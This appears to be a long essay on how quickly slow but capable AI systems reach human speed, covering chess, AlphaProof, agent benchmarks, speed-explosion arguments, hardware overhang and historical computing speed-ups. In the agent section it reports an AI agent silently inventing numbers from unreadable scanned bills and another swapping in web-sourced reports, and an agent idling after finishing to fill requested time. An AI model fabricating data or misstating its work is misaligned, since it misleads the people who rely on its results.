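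Chess programs on ordinary computers were well behind Kasparov, whose Elo rating was around 2,800. In the 2024 exchange, Erdil put programs on commercial hardware at 2,400 to 2,500. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimates that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 points. If doubling its time has the same effect, a home computer would have needed between 5 and 13 doublings to close the gap, or 32 to 10,000 times as long per move. Starting from a human pace of three minutes a move, each of the computer's moves would have taken between an hour and a half and three weeks.

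This estimate assumes that the gains continue through every doubling and that the memory is large enough. The second reader doubted both assumptions. At the slow end of the estimate, a 40-move game would have taken more than two years. Home computers of 1997 could probably have played at Kasparov's level very slowly, but a forecaster would be right not to count this, because a calculation isn't a finished run.

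Ordinary hardware caught up with Deep Blue in about nine years. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer with two processors, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten, against strong players who were not the world's best. The phone examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so most of the improvement must have come from choosing better positions to examine and judging them more accurately. This is good evidence for McCarthy's prediction that programs would eventually play at human level with far less computation.

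Chess also shows how hard it can be to date the start of a slow stage. Grace describes programs taking about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, with no sudden jump. Backgammon took about two decades. When a skill improves this gradually, the slowdown factor against the champion falls a little every year, so the date of the first "slow but champion-level" program depends on how much time the program is allowed per move.

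Another participant in the 2024 exchange asked whether machines had ever reached human level at a task while running very slowly, and then still not become much faster than people after two more decades of work. The participant thought the answer was "trivially" no, because until fairly recently computers became orders of magnitude faster over any such period. Systems would have sped up even if nobody had come to understand the task better. Chess and speech recognition are therefore weaker evidence about today's slow systems than they seem. Recent cases are more useful, particularly those in which the speed gap closed too quickly for better chips to explain it.

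### Olympiad mathematics

AlphaProof's proofs at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad are a counterexample to the claim that AI is always fast when it first succeeds. They also don't fit Erdil's explanation very well, because people credited the machine before it worked at human speed. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that some solutions had taken up to three days, and still compared the score with the students'. Gowers objected to the comparison, but the result still made the news.

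Speed varied greatly within the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 proved its geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. Together, the two systems earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems' times do not include the translation.

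AlphaProof was slow on hard problems because it kept training during the exam. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how it learned to find proofs by practising on millions of problems. When ordinary search failed on a problem, it generated a huge number of variations, including easier versions, learned from the ones it could prove, and kept returning to the original. This took three days.

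Tests on past olympiad problems show what the extra computation achieved. A chip-minute here is one of Google's AI chips working for a minute.

| Computation for each problem | Algebra solved | Number theory solved | Combinatorics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 chip-days, including the extra training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |

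The largest computation budget is 36,000 times the smallest. AlphaProof solved a large share of the algebra and number theory problems with very little computation, but needed far more to solve another quarter to a third of them. It was slow on problems at the edge of its ability and quick on the rest. Reporting only that "AI takes three days", or only that it takes 19 seconds, leaves out this variation.

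The results also separate slowness from inability. Extra computation helped a lot on algebra and number theory, so the poor results on small budgets were partly a matter of speed. The same enormous increase added about six percentage points on combinatorics, where the systems lacked something other than time. Both problems the systems failed to solve in the 2024 contest were combinatorics.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini scored 35 points out of 42 within the contest's time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The system read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI to earn full marks, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model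 is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* says two Chinese companies reported perfect scores that month.

The 20-fold speedup that year came from a new Google DeepMind system that worked differently, rather than from speeding up AlphaProof. Luong and Lockhart had helped to train the new system on a collection of good solutions. It also explored several possible solutions at once and combined them, which shortens the wait by using more computation in parallel. The 2025 result shows that AI matched human speed on most olympiad problems within a year of its first slow success. It does not show that an olympiad proof had become cheap, because Luong and Lockhart do not give the cost.

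AlphaProof also counts against the suggestion that any machine-learning system at human level can do the task significantly faster than a human, because it could not do so on its hardest problems in 2024. This case is consistent with Erdil's version, in which the slow stage exists but is short. However, olympiad problems are famous, and several of the richest companies in the world were competing to solve them, so a less prestigious task might have stayed slow for longer.

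### Agents against hired workers

Much of the current evidence concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running programs, opening files and using websites. Studies usually find, as METR did, that when an agent completes a task, it finishes sooner than a person would.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They chose 16 realistic computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing or design, such as checking attendance records, modelling share prices and designing a company's web page. For each task, they hired three qualified freelancers and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one using an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model. This produced 48 recordings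 of humans and 64 of agents.

On tasks that a person and an agent both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them more than eight times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% below those of the freelancers, and some of their speed came from skipping difficult parts of the tasks. In one task, an agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. In another, the agent had trouble with the company reports it had been given and searched the web for others.

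Wang and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the main comparison to successes, which is reasonable but brings back Erdil's objection in another form. The agents probably completed the tasks that suited them, mostly those a short program can handle. The comparison doesn't measure how long an agent would need for the rest. Agents might have completed some of those given ten times as long, and these would be the slow successes that the dispute is about. The study also had only 16 tasks, so the 88.3% is an average over few cases.

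The human times also include some AI help, since AI tools appeared in about a quarter of the freelancers' recordings. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower. The slowdown was largely because they had to check and repair the results, though less expert people may also have been more likely to hand everything over. An agent's eightfold lead in speed can disappear once somebody has to be responsible for its work. An agent costs $2.39 per task and a person costs $24.79, so an employer saves $22.40 by using the agent, but paying somebody to check the result for about an hour can cancel that saving.

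The AI agent Manus had failed some data analysis because it could not navigate to the right files. In a small trial, a person collected the files first, and the agent then completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

### Longer tasks in 2026

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. More recent experiments let agents work for hours or days, which costs more. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or improving a model. Each task had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and each model tried it three times. The average cost of a task ranged from $3.90 with LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7.

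At $89.90 a task, Opus 4.7 would cost about $7.50 an hour if every run lasted 12 hours and $45 an hour if every run lasted two. Runs that stopped early would cost more per hour. Li and colleagues priced every input at the full rate, without the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed, so real bills would have been lower. Even $45 an hour is less than most AI companies pay a researcher. But only three of 252 top solutions counted as new approaches, and the others mainly adapted or combined known techniques, so the agents were not doing everything a researcher does.

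A slightly higher score could cost much more. On the best of three attempts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772, but GPT-5.5 cost $16.50 a task and Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much. The gap was wider on the average attempt (0.739 against 0.663), so part of the extra money paid for reliability. AlphaProof similarly did most of its work with little compute and used much more on the rest.

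An agent's running time can differ from the time it needs, because the agent can stop too early or carry on after it has finished. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. They removed the tasks' usual time limits and ran a clock that the agents could not see. On each task, the longest period requested was 16 times the shortest. When asked for the longest period rather than the shortest, GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times as long, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times as long.

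Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to require, however long it was told to work. On the longest requests, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about a third of the requested time. On one open-ended programming problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150. Astra kept to the requested time much better, but in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then wait for the time to pass.

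So two agents with the same ability can have very different running times, and if a company publishes the longer one, it may reflect how long the agent was told to work more than how long it needed. To measure the slowdown factor fairly, researchers would record when a satisfactory result first existed and time skilled people on the same task in the same way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied agents' control over their running time, not their speed relative to people, so their figures cannot show whether agents are faster than humans on these longer tasks.

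### Using a computer like a person

Agents may still be slower than people at operating ordinary software through the screen, since each click may require the model to process a new image and think about it. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls on tasks that took a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, which is about 18 seconds of the person's time per call. An agent that takes less than 18 seconds per call will usually finish before the person, while one that thinks for a minute before every click will take more than three times as long.

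Whether an AI agent succeeds matters more than whether it finishes first. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a version of the earlier benchmark, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes, but only 20.6% of longer tasks. Agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, though they still did many of the individual steps correctly. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

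More time would help with some of these failures. Higher reasoning settings raised the scores, though they used many more tokens. But XLANG Lab expects progress to depend less on longer budgets than on agents that can keep track of the whole task and catch their errors. If that is right, more time alone would not turn most of these failures into successes.

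## The argument that speed follows intelligence

If AI systems reliably become fast within a few years of their first success, it matters much less whether a milestone includes a speed requirement. Many people expect this, and their reasoning can be summarized as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A method that works slowly on one machine can run unchanged on a faster one.
2. Faster machines, or more efficient code, will come.
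3. Success attracts money and effort, and people will use some of it to speed the system up.
4. A system that runs faster gives its results sooner.
5. So a system that equals skilled people in everything but speed will soon equal them in speed too.

Bostrom gave a version of this argument in the 1998 paper on superintelligence. He starts with a human-level AI and supposes that nobody improves its software and that it learns nothing new. If the hardware doubles in speed after 18 months, the same AI will think twice as fast. A few more doublings produce what some people called *weak superintelligence*, a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. Three doublings, for example, would make it eight times as fast in four and a half years. Bostrom also expected funding to rise once AI reached human level, because improvements to it would then be far more valuable.

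Bostrom's AI seems to start at roughly human speed and then become faster. A slow but capable system starts below human speed, so it needs some of the same doublings just to reach that speed.

### How long catching up would take

Suppose that a system's slowdown factor is *F* and that its speed doubles every *T* years. After *t* years it runs 2^(*t*/*T*) times as fast as at first, so its slowdown factor has fallen to *F*/2^(*t*/*T*). This reaches 1 when

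time to speed parity = *T* × log₂(*F*),

where log₂(*F*) is the number of times that *F* has to halve to get down to 1.

| Slowdown factor | Doublings needed | If speed doubles every 18 months | If speed rises tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 72 | 6.2 | 9 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 30 years | 6 years |

The forecast depends much more on the rate of progress than on the slowdown factor. If the true factor is 2,000 and a forecaster assumes 1,000, the forecast is too short by only one doubling. If speed doubles every three years and the forecaster assumes 18 months, the forecast time is half the true time.

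Speed gains from better chips and better code multiply. If chips double the speed every 18 months and code doubles it every 12, the combined doubling time is about seven months. A 1,000-fold speedup would then take about six years, instead of fifteen with better chips alone.

The formula stays the same after a system reaches human speed. If speed increases tenfold each year, a system that is ten times slower than people becomes ten times faster than people in two years. The same change takes ten years if speed doubles every 18 months.

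Bostrom's dates for brain simulation come from the same arithmetic. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 was about 67 times too slow, or about six doublings short. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, six doublings take six to nine years.

The formula assumes that the doublings continue until the system reaches speed parity. For perfect chess by exhaustive search, which has a slowdown factor of about 10^98, it predicts parity in about 490 years. The machine would then have to finish 10^116 lines of play a second, which no physical computer could do. The formula is only useful for slowdown factors that a plausible number of doublings could cover.

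### More processors instead of faster ones

The first premise was most convincing when every new processor ran old programs faster. That largely ended in the mid-2000s, when the speed of single processors stopped rising quickly, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead. A program written to do its steps one after another gains almost nothing from a second processor. Programmers have to rewrite it so that parts of the work can run side by side, if the work allows that.

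Bostrom anticipated this change in a postscript from August 2000. It describes Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was planning, which would get its power from a huge number of processors rather than dramatically faster ones. Bostrom concluded that Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every one to two years, should be read as a claim about how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. This reading makes sense for predicting when AI will first work, but it gives less support to the claim that AI will then speed up, because a machine with twice as many processors may run two minds at the old speed instead of one mind at double speed.

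One reply is that thinking may be well suited to parallel hardware, since the brain itself relies on huge numbers of slow neurons working at once. Bostrom expected simulated brains to divide easily among many processors, and the calculations inside each layer of a language model divide well too. But adding chips stops increasing speed at some point, which Erdil put at 48 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. More processors can help a great deal when a system is slow because each step has too much arithmetic, but much less when it is slow because it needs millions of steps that each depend on the last.

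A philosophical objection is that running a program faster may not amount to thinking faster. Proudfoot and Copeland (2012), in *AI's Promise*, discuss people who hope to copy their minds into computers and "think a thousand times faster". They point out that nobody knows whether the brain is the kind of computational device a computer could imitate. Even a perfect simulation of a brain might lack a mind.

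This is a serious problem for the brain simulation route, which Bostrom considered one of the most likely. It matters much less for a slow but capable system, which already does the task and runs on a computer. The hypothetical system that took twelve weeks to do an audit would take six on a machine that ran every step twice as fast, whether or not the machine could be said to think.

### Whether the doublings will come

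In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) doubts that computing can keep progressing at its old rate. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. An economic study cited in the paper found that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it already had.

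In his 1998 paper, Bostrom thought Moore's law would have little predictive power beyond about 2012, after which forecasters would have to ask directly what was physically possible.

How damaging this is depends on the slowdown factor. Overcoming a factor of 10 takes between three and four doublings of speed, and better code could supply some of them even if chips stopped improving. Thorstad objects to claims that machines will improve by many orders of magnitude, and he grants that declining research productivity may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Overcoming a factor of 1,000,000 takes about 20 doublings, and his doubts are a serious objection to expecting that much improvement.

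### Whether success brings money

The speed of AI systems depends on budgets as well as on chips. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, but that for several decades researchers hardly got any. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec describes AI laboratories using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. All of them ran at about a million instructions a second. Computing became a thousand times cheaper, enough for ten doublings of speed on a constant budget, but the researchers' funding fell just as fast.

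Ten doublings would have brought a system with a slowdown factor of 1,000 to speed parity. Instead, a program running on the latest laboratory computer in 1988 would have been about as slow as one in 1965.

A defender of the argument can reply that this happened because AI had disappointed people, while the third premise is about what happens after a success. That seems right about the programs of the 1970s, which did not do skilled work at human level, so their owners had little reason to pay for speed. But a system can reach human level at something few people will pay for, and then nobody may bother to make it faster.

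An owner whose customers are willing to wait may also prefer to spend money on running more copies rather than on speed. Hutter similarly points out that in a society of software minds, no individual thinks faster if all the new computing power goes into creating more individuals. People might also decide against speeding up a system they consider dangerous. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention among the things that could stop machines from improving. Hutter considers disinclination the most likely of these, though still not very likely.

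### Better answers instead of quicker ones

Even if faster machines arrive and there is money to pay for them, designers may use the extra speed to make the system reason more about each problem, so that it gives better answers but takes as long as before.

In chess, for example, a program with three minutes for a move doesn't need to answer in one second, so its designers let it search for the full three minutes and used faster hardware to make it play better. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while the computing power available to them grew exponentially. Thorstad cites a study that found the same linear gains from exponentially more computing in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

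Thorstad uses these results against the idea that machine intelligence will explode. They are a weak objection to the idea that a slow system will speed up, and in chess they support it. If each doubling of computing adds a fixed number of rating points, it narrows a program's gap with a human champion by the same number. The program then needs only half as much time to play as well as the champion. So when the rating rises at a constant rate, the slowdown factor halves at regular intervals, as the formula for speed parity assumes.

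The objection does show why slow AI might remain common. Imagine that the leading system takes three days to solve the hardest problems it can, that its speed rises tenfold every year, and that its designers use all of the added speed to attack harder problems. A year later, the leading system still takes three days on its hardest problems. But it can solve the original problems, using the original method, in about seven hours, and a year after that in 43 minutes. Someone who looked only at the newest achievements would conclude that AI never gets faster, even though its speed on the same task had risen a hundredfold in two years.

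The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend if it is limited to a fixed task. Even then, it describes what owners could do, and they may choose not to offer the same quality at a higher speed.

### Work that waits for the world

Some results depend on more than calculation. A chemist who designs a new battery has to build it and then charge and discharge it many times, and a faster computer doesn't make the battery wear out sooner. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

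speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight months of thinking and two months of experiments, so that *p* is 0.8. If the thinking becomes 10 times faster, it takes 0.8 months and the project takes 2.8 months, about 3.6 times faster than before. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project is 4.8 times faster. Even with instant thinking, the experiments would still take two months, so the project can be at most 5 times faster.

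Thorstad uses the same reasoning, without naming it, to argue that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process of improvement. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up and the rest doesn't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

However, Amdahl's law gives little reason to doubt that the machine can match human speed. The experiments take two months for a human chemist too. Once the machine thinks as fast as the chemist, it finishes the project in the same ten months, however much of that time is waiting. The law limits how much faster than the chemist the machine can eventually finish the project.

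It also makes slow systems look better on work of this kind. A machine that thinks ten times more slowly than the chemist needs 82 months for the project, 8.2 times as long as the chemist. If the project had been two months of thinking and eight of experiments, the machine would have needed 28 months, only 2.8 times as long. When work is mostly waiting, thinking faster or slower changes the total time fairly little.

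A faster thinker might reduce the share of waiting by planning experiments more carefully, so that fewer are needed, or by replacing some with calculations. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can ask "what if" in their heads instead of trying everything out. He expected computers that run such simulations at much higher speeds to bring a change as great as the one that separated people from other animals. Simulations can replace experiments only where they are accurate. The accuracy of a battery simulation, for example, depends on the chemistry in the program, which someone has to check against real batteries.

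### When the AIs do the hardware research

In the argument so far, human researchers set the pace at which machines speed up. In a stronger version, AIs take over the research. Yudkowsky made this argument in 1996, in a few lines that Chalmers and Hutter both quote. He starts from a trend in which computing speed doubles every two years. Each doubling takes researchers two years of work, so if the researchers are AIs, it takes two years as the AIs experience them. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work."

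AIs that think at human speed need two calendar years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast and fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. After that they need six months, three months and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

In theory, the AIs complete infinitely many doublings within four years of starting. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and distinguishes it from an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit, so even a series of doublings that stops early could make AIs far faster than people. Hutter remarks that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense implies its own breakdown, through a sudden acceleration instead of the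 slowdown people usually expect.

The series needs strong assumptions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, spelled them out for an imaginary civilisation of human minds running on computers:

- The researchers, their customers and the investors who pay for the factories all run on the chips that those factories make.
- Robots and instruments speed up along with the minds that use them.
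- Each mind gets faster even when the progress in chips comes from adding processors.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last, and the chips do not run into physical limits.

The essay calls this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to show how strong feedback changes a growth curve. According to Chalmers, the 1996 article is now labeled "obsolete", and in his later work Yudkowsky does not endorse its argument from hardware trends.

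*Sustained Strong Recursion* also explains why ordinary chip design doesn't already behave like this, although chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chips would double in perhaps 19 months instead of 18. One reader strongly disagreed, because engineers have to simulate a modern chip before they can make it. Yudkowsky replied that they could run the simulations on clusters of older machines. Whoever is right, the engineers think no faster when their computers improve. If they ran on the chips, then chips from six doublings ahead would let them do everything 64 times as fast.

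A pause in progress would not necessarily stop the series. If the researchers run 64 times as fast as people and get stuck for ten years of their own time, about eight calendar weeks pass. But if they have to wait two calendar years for a factory, that is 128 years of their own time.

Thorstad's point about research productivity weakens the series less than one might expect. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while capacity doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If that continued, the AIs would need 14% more work for each doubling but would do it at twice the speed, and the total would grow from 4 years to about 4 years and 8 months. The series would fail to converge only if each doubling took at least twice as much effort as the last. That could happen as chips approach physical limits, so the past average may be too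 optimistic.

Time spent waiting weakens the argument more. Suppose that one-fifth of the two years needed for each doubling is spent building factories and testing chips, and that this part never speeds up. Each doubling would then take at least about five months. Ten doublings would take 7.2 years instead of about 4, and infinitely many would take forever. There would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, though a civilisation whose computers double in speed every five months would still be changing very fast.

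Another problem is that the series starts with AIs that already work at human speed, so it cannot explain how a slow system becomes fast. If AIs 64 times slower than humans did the research alone, they would need 128 years to double their speed once and 252 years to reach human speed. Human researchers who doubled the AIs' speed every two years would get them there in 12. People would therefore have to do most of the early work, unless large numbers of slow AIs could share it.

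Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's own model is about numbers of researchers and not about how fast each one thinks. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

*c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. *A* is a constant, chosen so that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years. In the first equation, money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make the price of computing fall faster. Together, the equations make *c* reach infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if the yearly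 budget would at first buy a tenth of a human-sized community, and about four and a half if it would buy a whole one.

A slow machine can contribute to this process. If the research divides well, ten machines working at a tenth of human speed count as one researcher. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within those 11 years was very likely. As he recognised, the argument's weak point is that it needs computing to keep getting exponentially cheaper, which depended on technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

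### Hardware overhang

A new system might not have to wait for faster machines, because much more computing power than it needs may already exist. In this situation, called *hardware overhang*, the system's owner can speed it up or copy it straight away.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, and its new system uses 100 of them to do research 50 times more slowly than a person. The company can start 100 copies the same day, and together they do as much research as two people. If all 10,000 chips could work on one line of reasoning without any loss, the company could instead have one researcher that works twice as fast as a person. In practice, the chips would lose time exchanging results, so copying is usually the easier way to use an overhang, though each copy is still as slow as the original.

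Whether there is an overhang depends on whether the method or the hardware arrives last. If researchers lack only the method, computers keep improving while they look for it, and the first system that works may be fast from the start. If they have the method but lack the computing power, their first successful system will probably run on the largest machine they can afford, at the slowest speed they can tolerate.

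Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was a greater obstacle than hardware, which suggests a large hardware overhang. McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough suggests an even larger one. Bostrom blamed the failures of the 1970s and 1980s on weak hardware. By October 2005, according to a later postscript, IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lowest estimate of the brain's processing power, but nobody had a program that made it think like a person. If that estimate was right, a hardware overhang began in about 2005.

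A slow first success is some evidence that the overhang is small. Developers who want to impress people have good reason to use more chips if that would shorten the wait. If the result still took them three days, either they had no more chips to spare or extra chips wouldn't have helped.

The evidence is weaker if the code was a prototype. Programmers often get something working first and remove the waste later. The system may then need only a tenth of the hardware, which creates an overhang. But a team that has spent years improving its code before the first success will already have made the easy savings.

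### How much notice a slow system gives

With no overhang, people have until speed parity to prepare. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, that could be 3 to 15 years at the rates of progress considered above. A large overhang could shorten this to the time it takes to start the program on more machines.

Solomonoff thought that the slow introduction of new technologies had helped people in the past by giving them time to understand the effects and adjust. A scientific community a hundred times as large might produce a century's worth of discoveries, from relativity to the digital computer, in a single year. He also warned that time alone is not enough, since people had many years to think about nuclear energy and, in his view, still used it badly.

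The number of years until a slow system matches human speed can overstate how much warning people get, because slow systems can have large effects before then. A million copies with a slowdown factor of 1,000 do as much work as a thousand people who never sleep, provided that the work can be divided among them. Those years also provide warning only if people outside the company know about the first success. And a different method may overtake the slow one, as when Gemini Deep Think followed AlphaProof within a year. If speed had doubled every 18 months, AlphaProof would have needed more than eight years to eliminate its slowdown factor of about 48 on its slowest problem.

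To estimate how much notice they have, governments would need to know how many chips the slow run used, how many more its owner could get, and whether extra chips would shorten the run or only allow more copies.

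## What earlier speed-ups in computing show

Like chess and speech recognition, weather forecasting, industrial planning and Bitcoin mining worked before they were fast. Their records are fuller, and help to show how much faster a slow method can become, how long that takes, and whether the speed-up comes from better machines or better methods.

### Weather forecasting

In 1904 the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by solving the equations that govern the air. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand and published the result in 1922, in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. He dreamed that people might some day "advance the computations faster than the weather advances", and that the forecasts would save more than they cost.

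The trial, which covered six hours of weather near Munich, achieved neither. ENS's *Lewis Fry Richardson*, a page from a Paris university, quotes Richardson's recollection that drawing up the forms and doing the sums took "the best part of six weeks". The calculation therefore ran about 168 times slower than the weather. Richardson thought that with practice people might work ten times faster, and that 32 of them could then just keep pace with the weather at two points on the map. At that rate, a map of 300 points would have needed about 4,800 people.

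Richardson's forecast was also badly wrong. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Towards Numerical Prediction*, the work took several months, and some of the changes it predicted could never happen on Earth. A faster calculation would have produced the same errors. Richardson's method was slow and did not yet work, so it is not an example of a slow but capable system.

Another 28 years passed before anyone made a forecast by computer. Besides the machine, forecasters needed regular measurements from high in the atmosphere and equations that a computer could solve in a reasonable time. The full equations include fast waves that have little effect on the weather, and the faster the waves, the shorter the time steps a stable calculation has to take. The meteorologist Jule Charney simplified the equations to remove these waves, which allowed much longer steps (Lynch 2008, *The ENIAC Forecasts*).

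In March 1950 five meteorologists began work on ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer at a US Army laboratory. Charney's group treated the atmosphere as a single layer and represented the map as a grid of 19 by 16 points, hundreds of kilometres apart. In 33 days and nights, the meteorologists produced four one-day forecasts. Each took about 24 hours, so they could just keep pace with the weather when ENIAC ran without failing, but it typically failed every few hours.

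The four ENIAC forecasts were a qualified success. Charney and his colleagues called one of them "uniformly poor". Lynch recreated all four and compared them with a no-change forecast, which assumes that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. On one common measure of error, the no-change forecast was better in three of the four cases. But on a measure of how well a forecast predicts the differences from place to place that matter to the weather, three of the ENIAC forecasts were clearly better. Evidence soon accumulated that this simple model could do about as well as forecasters working by hand.

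Charney called the 24 hours "purely a technological problem". Two years later, the group made the same forecast in five minutes on von Neumann's new computer in Princeton, 288 times as fast. Much of the original delay came from ENIAC's small working memory. It could hold only a dozen or so numbers, so the team had to punch intermediate results onto cards and feed them back in, about 100,000 cards in all. Forecasting by computer became routine within about five years of the experiment.

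Lynch and Lynch (2008), in *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, repeated the ENIAC calculation on a mobile phone that used about 1.5 watts, compared with 140,000 for ENIAC.

| Machine | Date | Time for a one-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1950 | About 24 hours |
| Von Neumann's computer at Princeton | 1952 | 5 minutes |
| IBM 5110, a desktop computer | By 1979 | About an hour |
| Sony laptop | By 2008 | 0.03 seconds |
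| Nokia 6300 phone | 2008 | Less than 1 second |

The laptop and phone times cover only the main part of the program. The laptop was about three million times faster than ENIAC, which is between 21 and 22 doublings in less than 60 years. That is one doubling every 2.7 years, slower than the 18 months that Lynch and Lynch give for Moore's law. One reason is that some of the progress went into making computers cheap and shrinking them from a machine that filled a large room to one that fits in a bag.

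Like the designers of chess programs, professional weather forecasters used the extra speed mainly to get better answers. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), a five-day forecast is now as good as a one-day forecast was in 1982. Weather services still need some of the largest computers available, and they still have to finish their calculations before the weather they are predicting arrives.

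### Linear programming

*Linear programming* finds the cheapest plan that meets a list of requirements, when costs and requirements are simple sums. For example, it can find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. George Dantzig devised the standard method, the simplex algorithm, in 1947. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that an early test on a diet problem with 77 variables took 120 person-days by hand. In 1953 a calculating machine solved a problem of similar size in about eight hours, a good part of which people spent feeding it cards.

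Machines overtook people at linear programming almost immediately, but the software was slow for the problems its users wanted to solve, such as scheduling an airline or planning a factory's production. Linear programming is therefore an imperfect parallel for an AI system that is slower than a skilled person. It has an advantage over most other cases, though, because people have measured separately how much hardware and software contributed to the speed-up.

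The best-known figures come from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster machines contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

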